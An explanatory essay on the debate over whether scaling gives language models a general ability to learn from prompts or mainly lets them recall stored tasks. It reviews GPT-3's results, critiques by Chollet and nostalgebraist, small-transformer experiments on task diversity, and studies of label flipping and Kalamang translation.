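# Does scale teach language models to learn? The scaling hypothesis and the memorization critique

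## What the scaling camp claims and what its critics deny

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text. The network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network takes in text, mostly from the internet, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of pieces of text that nobody has labelled or explained to the network.

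The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple networks grow steadily more intelligent as model size, data and computing power increase. Its stronger advocates add that a model trained on enough varied text goes beyond memorizing and develops a general ability to learn. The memorization critique is the objection that models succeed by retrieving and recombining stored answers and procedures, without learning anything new. Almost everyone on both sides agrees that the models have become very capable, but they disagree about what happens when a model is given a task its training did not cover.

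### Learning from a prompt

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed. A user types some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. In an example from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who works on language processing, the prompt gives the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, then asks for the capital of Brazil. A good model continues with Brasília. This technique, which gives the model some worked examples before a new case, is called few-shot prompting. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The older method, fine-tuning, changes the weights by training the model further on a dataset for one task, often with many thousands of labelled examples.

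In-context learning means improving at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training on many tasks so that a system can pick up new ones quickly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the two as nested loops. The model builds up skills during pretraining, the slow outer loop, and applies them to the task at hand when it reads a prompt, the fast inner loop. Ordinary text sometimes repeats the same small task several times within one passage, so a model that predicts text gets some practice at the inner loop without anyone arranging it.

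The capitals prompt also shows why calling this "learning" is contentious. The training text already pairs Brazil with Brasília, so the three examples only indicate which question the model should answer. This is task recognition, in which the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows. In task learning, the model uses the prompt to acquire a mapping or rule it did not already have, as with sums in which the plus sign has an invented meaning that can be inferred only from the examples. The contested claim is that scale produces general meta-learning, which also works on tasks unlike those in training.

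### GPT-3 and its first readers

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any comparable predecessor, and Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several (few-shot), which equalled or beat fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. The team also trained seven smaller versions and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. They suggested that larger models are perhaps better meta-learners. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

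The trivia result is more impressive as a score than as evidence of learning. Seeing one trivia question answered seldom helps answer another, so the seven points gained from examples presumably reflect a better grasp of what sort of answer the test requires. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms should "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch while reading the prompt or recognizes patterns from training, and that they meant "meta-learning" to cover both. They also included tasks that training text was unlikely to contain directly, such as unscrambling words and using an invented word after a single definition.

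Many readers were unimpressed. nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2 (OpenAI's model of the year before) and found the few-shot results both small and hard to interpret. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, scores rose with the first example but stayed nearly flat as more were added, which is an odd shape for a learning curve. The arithmetic test bothered him more. Brown and colleagues put fifty solved sums in the prompt before posing another, and he doubted that the fiftieth could convey anything the forty-ninth had not. If the model had picked up ordinary addition from its training text, the examples could only indicate that ordinary addition was the task. He separated "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now". If the model instead had a general capacity for abstract rules, it ought to handle made-up arithmetics too. That would have been a startling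 discovery, but nobody had tested it. The result he thought most remarkable got little space in the paper. GPT-3 was given a definition of "farduddle", a bout of fast jumping up and down, and wrote a sensible sentence with the word. It succeeded in all six tries at this kind of task, though six is a small sample.

A commenter under nostalgebraist's *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* objected that the full-sized model could suddenly do several tasks that the smaller ones could not, and took this as evidence of generalization. nostalgebraist saw mostly flat or noisy curves in the same plots, and later judged that most of his criticisms had held up. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast now looks wrong, but later systems have had a good deal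 of training beyond pretraining, so its failure does not show that GPT-3's admirers were right about what prompts do.

The best-known admirer was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) partly out of anger at the lukewarm reception. He was struck that OpenAI had not set out to build a meta-learner. The model was trained only to predict the next word, using a two-year-old architecture, yet the ability to pick up a task from examples appeared and grew with size. He attributed this to the variety of internet text, which poses so many different problems that a network predicts best by working out, as it reads, which problem it faces. He also quoted the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose team had seen meta-learning emerge in networks with memory without being designed in, and who said, "You can't stop it." Botvinick's remark supports the idea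 that meta-learning can arise unplanned, but he was speaking of training on a series of interrelated tasks, which leaves open whether the result carries over to tasks of another kind.

### Branwen's case, and his doubts about it

Branwen defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each module, and scale only makes each module better.

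The strong version rests on what Branwen called the pretraining thesis. A model that predicts text one character at a time starts out guessing blindly and needs 8 bits of information per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5 bits, spelling and vocabulary to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Branwen offers these figures as illustrations. Humans need about 0.7 bits, and the remaining gap between a fluent model and a human must come from harder things, such as keeping track of who is dead in a story or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. These contribute very little to the average. Always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. On this argument, the last small improvements require the most understanding, and a model that predicted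 text as well as a person would have to understand what a person does.

Branwen never found this argument convincing on its own. He called it "logically impeccable" but compared it to a magic trick, because many algorithms would achieve intelligence in theory if they had a computer larger than the universe. In practice, the necessary text might not exist, or the network might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase forever without learning anything deeper. He came to believe the thesis because GPT-3 worked and performance was still following the same trend as models grew. His belief is therefore an empirical bet that can fairly be tested. The thesis also describes what a perfect predictor would need, whereas a real, imperfect model might reach its level of performance by memorizing a great deal. Branwen's answer is that memorizing every case eventually becomes less efficient than learning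 the rule.

Four years later, in his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* of August 2024, Branwen said that "there is no general master algorithm", which fits poorly with the popular picture of his views. In his account, intelligence is search over Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealization of computer programs, and more intelligence is more computing power to search through more and longer ones. A large network is then a huge ensemble of small models, each fitted to some small problem, and fluid intelligence results when their solutions recombine. Patel objected that his clever friends seem to have more horsepower across the board, which sounds more like a master algorithm than a long list of tricks. Branwen replied that more search looks like more horsepower from the outside.

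On this view, the network contains many small programs rather than one procedure that works for everything, so "general" could mean one of two things. The first is that the programs are varied enough to cover most of what people ask, which a critic could accept. The second is that the model can search through and recombine them while it reads a prompt, and so reach a procedure that appeared nowhere in its training. Branwen's remarks are compatible with both readings, but the timing of the search matters. If it all happens during pretraining, the finished model can use only the programs it already has, and his account becomes hard to distinguish from the memorization critique. The second reading does yield general meta-learning, but as a matter of degree, because recombination reaches only some distance beyond the training tasks and that distance has to be measured.

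### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is often grouped with Branwen but argues differently. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he counts orders of magnitude. Physical computing power for the leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms contributed about as much again. He multiplies the two into "effective compute", which he estimated had risen by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and expected to rise by about five more by the end of 2027. He adds "unhobbling", his word for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools. He thought these trends together made it "strikingly plausible" that models would be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027.

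In-context learning plays a small part in his argument. He discussed it under longer prompts, one kind of unhobbling, and gave the example of a Google model that picked up a little-documented language from a dictionary and grammar in its prompt. He also hoped that long prompts would let a model settle into a job as a new employee does, by reading the company's documents. He admitted that pretraining does badly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student rereads it, argues about it and gets exercises wrong. He expected the laboratories to close that gap with new methods but acknowledged that they might not.

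Public data up to June 2025 mostly matched Aschenbrenner's estimates. Investment, chip production and electricity use were following his forecasts, computing power and algorithmic progress were roughly following them, and revenue was some months behind. These trends don't show how the models learn, because a network would improve with compute whether it was storing more procedures or getting better at acquiring them. The benchmarks he cites have the same limitation. The best scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, rose from about 5% to over 90% in around three years, but developers knew the test, and the training data were full of similar problems. His forecast could come true even if the critics are right, provided that most of an AI researcher's work resembles work already written down.

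### Buying skill with data

The strongest form of the critique predates GPT-3 by six months. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI research had been measuring skill when it should have measured intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and we can infer that the same person could learn other things. The inference fails for a machine because its developers can produce the skill by building knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying enormous quantities of training data.

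Chollet makes the second point with a lookup table. The table is a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right response, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one on file. It generalizes only to situations close to those it has stored, and more data never makes it generalize any further. Yet given unlimited examples, it will master any video game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to this. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

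The argument is uncomfortable when applied to language models, because the internet is about the densest sample of human tasks anyone could collect. By this reasoning, even a high exam score shows only that the exam is similar to something in the sample. Branwen replies to people who dismiss a model as "just" memorized web pages that if AI ever succeeds, it will be by reducing intelligence to "just" something. That is a good answer to anyone who objects to the mechanism, but not to Chollet, who objects to how much experience a model needs to acquire its skills. Chollet also wrote that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly, and that to show this, researchers would have to control for built-in knowledge, experience and the novelty of the task.

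He has kept to the distinction since. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him calling intelligence "a process" and skill its output. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest in the series of puzzle tests that grew out of his proposal. The test measures efficiency by counting how many moves a system needs, compared with people, to solve an environment it has never seen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the fair worry that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

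The two camps are closer in principle than their tone suggests. Chollet does not believe in unlimited generality either. He compares the human mind to the human body, which evolved for the savanna and can also swim and climb Everest, but would be useless on Venus. In 2020, Branwen suggested testing models like GPT-3 with something like Chollet's puzzles.

### What each side should expect

Each camp's position implies some predictions, though neither camp has listed them. Some evidence comes from theory and from small models that researchers train from scratch on invented tasks, where they control the task diversity (the number and variety of distinct tasks in the training data). If the scaling camp is right, a network should store individual tasks when there are few and switch to a procedure for learning new ones once there are enough. A defender of the memorization critique can accept that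 this switch happens and still predict that the procedure fails outside the range of the training tasks.

The experiments on large language models vary the prompt. If models are learning tasks from the prompt, they should follow examples that contradict their training, and more examples of an unfamiliar rule should keep improving their performance. If prompts only trigger task recognition, wrong answers in the examples should do little harm as long as the model can still identify the task, but a small change to the rules of a familiar task should hurt performance a lot.

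Tasks that nobody could have rehearsed can test these claims on frontier systems. If scale produces general meta-learning, newer models should need fewer attempts at such tasks, eventually about as few as people need, without special preparation. If the critics are right, models should score well mainly after developers have trained them on similar tasks or built the missing skill into the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. A model that succeeds on mildly unfamiliar tasks but fails on very unfamiliar ones would not settle the dispute, because Chollet's account and Branwen's 2024 account both allow for that result.

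## Why varied training might force general learning: theory and small-model experiments

The memorization critique assumes that a network can go on storing answers and procedures as its training data grow. Branwen replies that learning the rule eventually becomes easier, an argument that rests on how he thinks the sub-models inside a large network compete. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the sub-models' errors average out, which biases the network toward simple solutions. But the sub-models a network learns first, he argues, are the easiest ones, which memorize pieces of the data or rely on superficial features. If training ends early, or the data are too uniform, the network never gets beyond these.

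With varied data, a memorizing sub-model must either get new cases wrong or grow to hold them, and Branwen expects it to lose out either way. In his example of addition, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorizing them is simpler at first. As sums accumulate, the table of stored sums grows while the method stays the same size. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums accurately "just is arithmetic".

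Branwen applies the same reasoning to the many small tasks in text. A network that stored a separate procedure for each task would grow large, as the addition table does, and a single procedure for learning the current task would be more compact. He expects a network to gain most from this single procedure when tasks resemble each other, but not too closely. It can practise very common tasks until it has a routine for each, and very rare ones offer too few examples for it to do better than memorize. He cites video games with computer-generated levels, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones.

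General meta-learning depends on this second step, which is less certain than the first. Addition is a single rule that covers every case, but the tasks in ordinary text may not share a procedure that is shorter than a list of those tasks.

### What an addition table costs

There are 10¹⁰ pairs of five-digit numbers, counting from 00000. Each sum lies between 0 and 199,998, so storing one takes about 17.6 bits, and a table of all the sums takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits. Whether GPT-3 could hold that table depends on how much each weight can store.

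In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this by training small GPT-style models on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern to discover, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of weights. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. At the paper's headline figure of 3.6, GPT-3's 175 billion weights could hold 6.3 × 10¹¹ bits. The five-digit table would fit, but it would take up more than a quarter of that capacity. The six-digit table has 10¹² entries of about 20.9 bits each, for a total of 2.1 × 10¹³ bits, about 33 times what the network can hold.

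The five-digit result depends on which capacity estimate is used. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and other measurements are lower. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of around 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for its own small transformers (the type of network GPT-3 uses). At 0.8 bits per weight the full table no longer fits, but it would if the network stored each pair only once, since the order of the two numbers makes no difference. The six-digit result holds with any of these estimates, because that table would need about 120 bits per weight and a weight occupies only 16 or 32.

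But no network needs the full table. It only has to store the sums in its training text, which are a tiny fraction of all possible sums. GPT-3 was trained on a few hundred billion tokens, fewer than the 10¹² possible six-digit sums. A table of the sums that did appear would fit easily in the network, so lack of space alone would not force it to learn to add.

Branwen's argument is stronger if it rests on prediction rather than limited memory. GPT-3's training covered only about half of its text collection, so the model saw most passages at most once. A memorized sum helps only when the same sum appears again, and long sums rarely do. A general method of adding helps with every sum, so it is useful even when memory is plentiful. This doesn't show that training finds the method, however. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on two-digit sums but usually wrong on five-digit ones.

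Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, and those results fit Branwen's account much better. The models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. As the dataset approached that size, their predictions on unseen text got worse. Once it exceeded capacity, the predictions improved quickly and the models retained less about particular passages. One possible explanation they give is that a model without room for each example has to share information between examples. Large language models train on far more text than they could store. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 could store about 3.6 gigabytes at the measured rate, and it trained on some 7 terabytes. But "generalizing" here means predicting more web text of the same sort. A model can get better at that by improving its grammar and keeping the more widely useful facts, without getting any better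 at picking up an unfamiliar task.

### Networks that learn to learn

To test the step from rules to tasks, researchers need to control how many tasks a network sees. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this by creating tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images with a random transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so that threes might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another. A transformer read a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

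With few training tasks, the network memorized them. It did as well on the first image of a familiar task as on the last, and could not do new tasks. With more tasks, its accuracy rose as it read the examples, but only on tasks from training (task recognition). With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also rose on tasks the network had never seen. After reading 99 labelled examples, a network trained only on digits classified 62% of clothing images correctly, compared with 51% for a network trained on such examples by gradient descent, the usual training method. On small colour photographs it got only 19% right, where guessing would get 10%.

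This is good evidence that a plain transformer can acquire a learning procedure from task diversity alone. It is weaker evidence for scale as people usually understand it, because a network's learning ability was better predicted by how much information it could carry forward from the examples than by its number of weights. The ability could take a long time to appear. In one run the error hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps, while the network picked up small biases in the training tasks and got worse at new ones, and then the error fell sharply. Kirsch and colleagues could remove the delay by making one arrangement of the labels more common than the rest, and they suspect that easy sub-tasks in language have the same effect.

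Regression, or fitting a line to data, allows a cleaner test because researchers can calculate how a memorizer and a learner should each answer. Suppose every task is a straight line through the origin, and training included only two lines, with slopes 1 and 4. The prompt gives two points from a new line with slope 2, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the value at 3. A memorizer assumes the line is one of the two from training. Slope 1 fits the points better, so it answers 3. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the slope from the points and shrinks it slightly to allow for noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, the estimate is (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.9, and the answer is about 5.7. The true value is 6. More points from the new line bring ridge regression closer to 6, while the memorizer puts even more weight on slope 1 and still answers 3.

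Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this experiment in eight dimensions with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's answers matched the memorizer's. With more tasks, they moved towards those of ridge regression. The team then trained the networks for longer on the same tasks, which ought to encourage memorizing. It did, but only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that, longer training brought the networks closer to ridge regression.

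The network probably didn't just have a stored task close to every new one. Doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the threshold, although the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. The transformer also beat a blurred memorizer that treats each stored task as a cloud of similar ones.

But the mechanism differs somewhat from the one Branwen described. On the training tasks, the memorizer always predicts at least as well as ridge regression, because those tasks are the only ones that occur. The networks above the threshold used the general method even though this gave them a higher training error. In small transformers, extra width or depth also raised the threshold, so a bigger network needed more varied training before it stopped memorizing.

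### In-context learning that fades

A network might eventually turn to memorizing if that gives the lower training error. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers to label handwritten characters, which the network could do either by copying the label from a matching example in the prompt or by remembering from training which label went with which character. In the test prompts they reassigned the labels at random, so that only copying would succeed. Accuracy on these tests rose well above chance and then fell again over tens of millions of training steps, while the training error kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the decline.

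Adding more characters slowed the fading, as did making a few characters common and many rare. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they thought the many rare items in text might explain why nobody had documented such fading in them. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later complicated this account, reporting that the network ends up combining remembered labels with information from the prompt, and that the competing strategies can also help each other develop.

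Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, brought the threshold and the fading under one account. They treat training as a contest between a memorizing strategy and a general one, and write the odds as

log-odds of memorizing = γN¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − C

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizer predicts the training data, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. Early in training N is small, so the penalty outweighs the better predictions and the network behaves like the general strategy. Later the better predictions outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorizing. Adding tasks lengthens the list to memorize and so increases C, which delays the switch more than proportionally. With three fitted constants, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in transformers' regression predictions.

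C is a precise version of the bloat in Branwen's argument. In his version the network memorizes first and generalizes later, but here the order is often reversed. Both orders make sense if training starts by favouring whatever is simpler, since a short table is simpler than an algorithm, which is simpler than a long table. This account also implies that capacity can work against generality, because wider networks were penalized less for complexity and memorized more. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, had found slower fading in wider networks, so the effect of size depends on the set-up even in toy settings.

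Researchers still disagree about whether the general strategy can last forever. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even at high task diversity, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a true threshold. In its experiments, the training time needed to memorize grew without limit as the number of tasks approached about 7,000, and it hypothesizes that above this number the network never memorizes.

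*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) predicts when a network will learn a general method and when it will memorize, using the data alone and without fitting any constants. Each document is a string of tokens drawn from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the K tokens in the vocabulary. A network that memorizes the topics has to estimate roughly D × K numbers, so it needs many more training tokens than that. The general method is to count how often each token has appeared so far in the document and add one to each count. If a token has appeared 9 times among the first 68 and the vocabulary has 32 tokens, its predicted probability is (9 + 1) / (68 + 32), or 10%. The amount of data needed to learn this method doesn't depend on the number of topics, so when there are many topics the network learns it before memorizing. The more topics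 there are, the longer the general method lasts. With a finite number of topics and unlimited training, a sufficiently flexible network still ends up memorizing.

In the latest and most deflating account, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorizing one. They took the regression problem from 2023 and replaced the transformer with kernel regression, a much simpler learner whose behaviour they could work out mathematically. As its data increased, it first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to ridge regression (the general solution), and finally the individual tasks. It passed through the general stage with only 16 training tasks.

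On this view, how closely the training tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, matters more than their number. A larger sample helps because it tends to follow the distribution more closely. When Turnbull and Simon removed the finer departures from that shape while keeping the number of tasks fixed, transformers took substantially longer to memorize. This gives critics of the scaling hypothesis some support, because it means the general method is a stage on the way to memorizing. But a model that stops at that stage can still solve tasks it has never seen.

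### New tasks and new kinds of task

All the new regression tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks, so only the numbers were new. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested functions of a different kind. They trained a transformer on about a billion sequences, some from straight lines and some from sine waves. Given a few points from either, it recognized the family and predicted well. They then tested it on weighted sums of a line and a sine wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. The network also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which appeared only about a hundred times in training.

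This looks like Chollet's lookup table, but with entries for families of functions instead of single situations. It also fits poorly with Branwen's later view that fluid intelligence comes from recombining small programs, because the network had a program for lines and a program for waves but could not add them. However, the network was small, it had only two families to learn from, and its training never rewarded adding them. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of tasks than on any fundamental capacity to generalize.

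In more recent theory, a network can go beyond its training distribution when the new tasks share enough structure with the old ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes tasks by low-dimensional subspaces, so tasks can share some structure. In that setting, diverse training enables a model to handle tasks from regions that had zero probability in training, and the same happened in experiments with GPT-2-style transformers. A sum of a line and a wave evidently didn't share enough structure with the training tasks, or the network had seen too few families to find what they had in common.

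### From toy tasks to text

Small-model experiments show that a transformer trained only to predict the next item can learn a procedure that solves tasks absent from its training. The memorization critique is therefore wrong if it means that such networks can only retrieve. It could still be right that they generalize only to tasks close to their training, but the toy experiments help much less with that question, because nobody knows how to measure distance between tasks in language.

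Raventós and colleagues found their threshold at a moderate number of tasks and took this as a hopeful sign for language, but they admitted that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks. Translating from French and translating from Spanish could be two tasks, or one task with different numbers. If Turnbull and Simon are right, counting the tasks wouldn't be enough anyway. Yadlowsky and colleagues had a more basic problem. When they tried to repeat their experiment with numbers turned into tokens, as a language model would receive them, they could not get the network to learn.

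The timing results are easier to apply to language models, at least roughly. Some tasks appear in web text millions of times and others hardly at all, so a single model could have memorized the common tasks while still relying on the prompt for the rare ones. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small transformer, trained on data with a few common classes and many rare ones, stored the common classes in its weights and used the prompt for the rare ones. If language models behave the same way, they will look like memorizers on familiar tasks even if they can learn, and only tasks that are rare or deliberately altered can show whether they do.

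## What large models learn from a prompt: experiments on language models

When examples in a prompt raise a model's score, the cause could be task recognition or task learning. Researchers can tell the two apart by adding or removing examples, putting wrong answers in the examples, or changing the rules of a familiar task, and seeing how the score changes.

### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each and counted only exact answers. Its addition scores were:

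| Numbers of up to | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five digits | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, its developers searched its training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%). GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. The search looked only for the usual ways of writing a sum on one line, so it would have missed sums in columns and tables. But memorization could explain a score of 80% only if the search had missed nearly all the memorized sums.

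So GPT-3 was not looking up stored answers, though it may still have used a stored procedure that was not very general. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers appear in training text. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested the hypothesis that a model good at addition has learned a general algorithm for it. The paper examined the internals of Gemma 2, a small Google model, and found that it had not learned one.

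None of this explains what the fifty examples contributed. nostalgebraist had objected that a model which knows addition shouldn't need them, and a later result supports him. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights added three-digit numbers with 98.3% accuracy given no examples, 98.5% with one and 98.6% with two. Examples had raised GPT-3's accuracy on the same kind of sum by 46 percentage points. Unlike GPT-3 at the time, this version of Gemma had been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction alone was probably enough to identify the task.

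Translation is another example. GPT-3's French-to-English score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 21.2 without examples to 39.2 with them. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist argued that nobody could learn French from a hundred sentence pairs, so the examples must have shown "an already competent translator" that the task was translation. He relied on experiments by another blogger, janus, who noticed that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. Averaged over a large dataset, a mixture of good translations and non-attempts looks like mediocre translation. Once janus had written a clear enough prompt, more examples did not help.

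This also weakens the finding that larger models gain more from examples, since a larger model may just be better at guessing what the prompt's author wants. nostalgebraist conceded, though, that arithmetic was the one case he knew of where an ability seemed to appear suddenly with scale. The next-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit problems only half the time.

The word puzzles in the GPT-3 tests are better evidence of learning. When the prompt showed words with random punctuation between the letters, GPT-3 recovered 8% of them with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought these puzzles were too artificial to be common in training text, and concluded that the model seemed to learn them from the prompt, though they could not be certain. However, GPT-3 recovered only 0.4% of words spelled backwards, even with a hundred examples,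 and most people would see that rule after one. It receives text in chunks that often span several letters, which may have hidden the pattern. But it could have learned to ignore stray punctuation from messy web pages in its training text.

### Examples with the wrong labels

A more direct method is to change the answers in the examples. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and ends with an unmarked one. Random labels still show that the task is to judge reviews and which two answers are allowed, but not which reviews get which answer. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels did little harm to performance, as one would expect if the examples mostly helped the model recognize the task. Wei and colleagues (2023) then reversed the labels, so that good reviews were "negative", and found that larger models followed the reversed labels despite the words'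 ordinary meaning.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) reconciled the two results by measuring recognition and task learning separately in three families of models, including GPT-3. Models did reasonably well through recognition alone, but recognition did not improve with model size or more examples. Task learning emerged as the models grew and kept improving with more examples. The scaling camp's account predicts this pattern, while a version of the memorization critique in which prompts only ever trigger recall does not.

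But reversing the labels requires the model to learn very little. It can already tell good reviews from bad ones, so it only has to work out which label goes with which group. Two labels can be assigned in two ways, so the examples need to supply only one bit of information, or about 7 bits for five labels, which can be assigned in 120 ways. Relabelling does not test whether a model can learn to sort reviews by a property it had no concept of, which would take much more information.

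A study of the models' internals fits this reading. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. Some heads push the model's internal state towards the region that represents the task's possible answers. Others turn it, within that region, towards the correct answer. The two groups work independently, so task learning is a real process in the model, but in these experiments it consists of choosing among answers the model already represents.

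### A language from one book

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, so a model that translates it must get most of what it needs from the prompt. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 Pro described putting a Kalamang textbook and dictionary in the prompt and having the model translate from English into Kalamang. Aschenbrenner made this his main example of how good in-context learning is. He called the translation human level, described in-context learning as "competitive with human sample efficiency", and said the model learned far more from the book this way than it would have from seeing it once in pretraining.

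*Cartridges* (2025) describes a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model has to translate to and from Kalamang using mainly one comprehensive grammar, along with a bilingual word list and a small set of translated sentences. *SIEVE* (2026) counts about 375 sentence pairs in that set. For comparison, a person who did not speak Kalamang attempted the same translations.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found problems with that comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The person could learn some Kalamang from the test itself, which would raise the human score and make the model's result more impressive. But Google also asked this person, who wasn't fluent, to rate the model's translations alongside their own, which could bias the result either way. "Human level" here therefore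 means roughly the level of one beginner.

Aycock and colleagues then tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated its translated examples and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as the one Aschenbrenner cited. The scores below use chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation in characters and words. Length is in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads.

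| Material in the prompt | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples looked up for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The book was ahead by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but its lead fell to 0.7 when the team presented the example sentences with word-by-word glosses. Scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations made no significant difference after the team controlled for this. The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea of a model studying a textbook. A simple program looked up sentences containing similar words and gave the model about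 800 tokens of them. This beat the whole book for translation into Kalamang and came within a point of it for translation into English.

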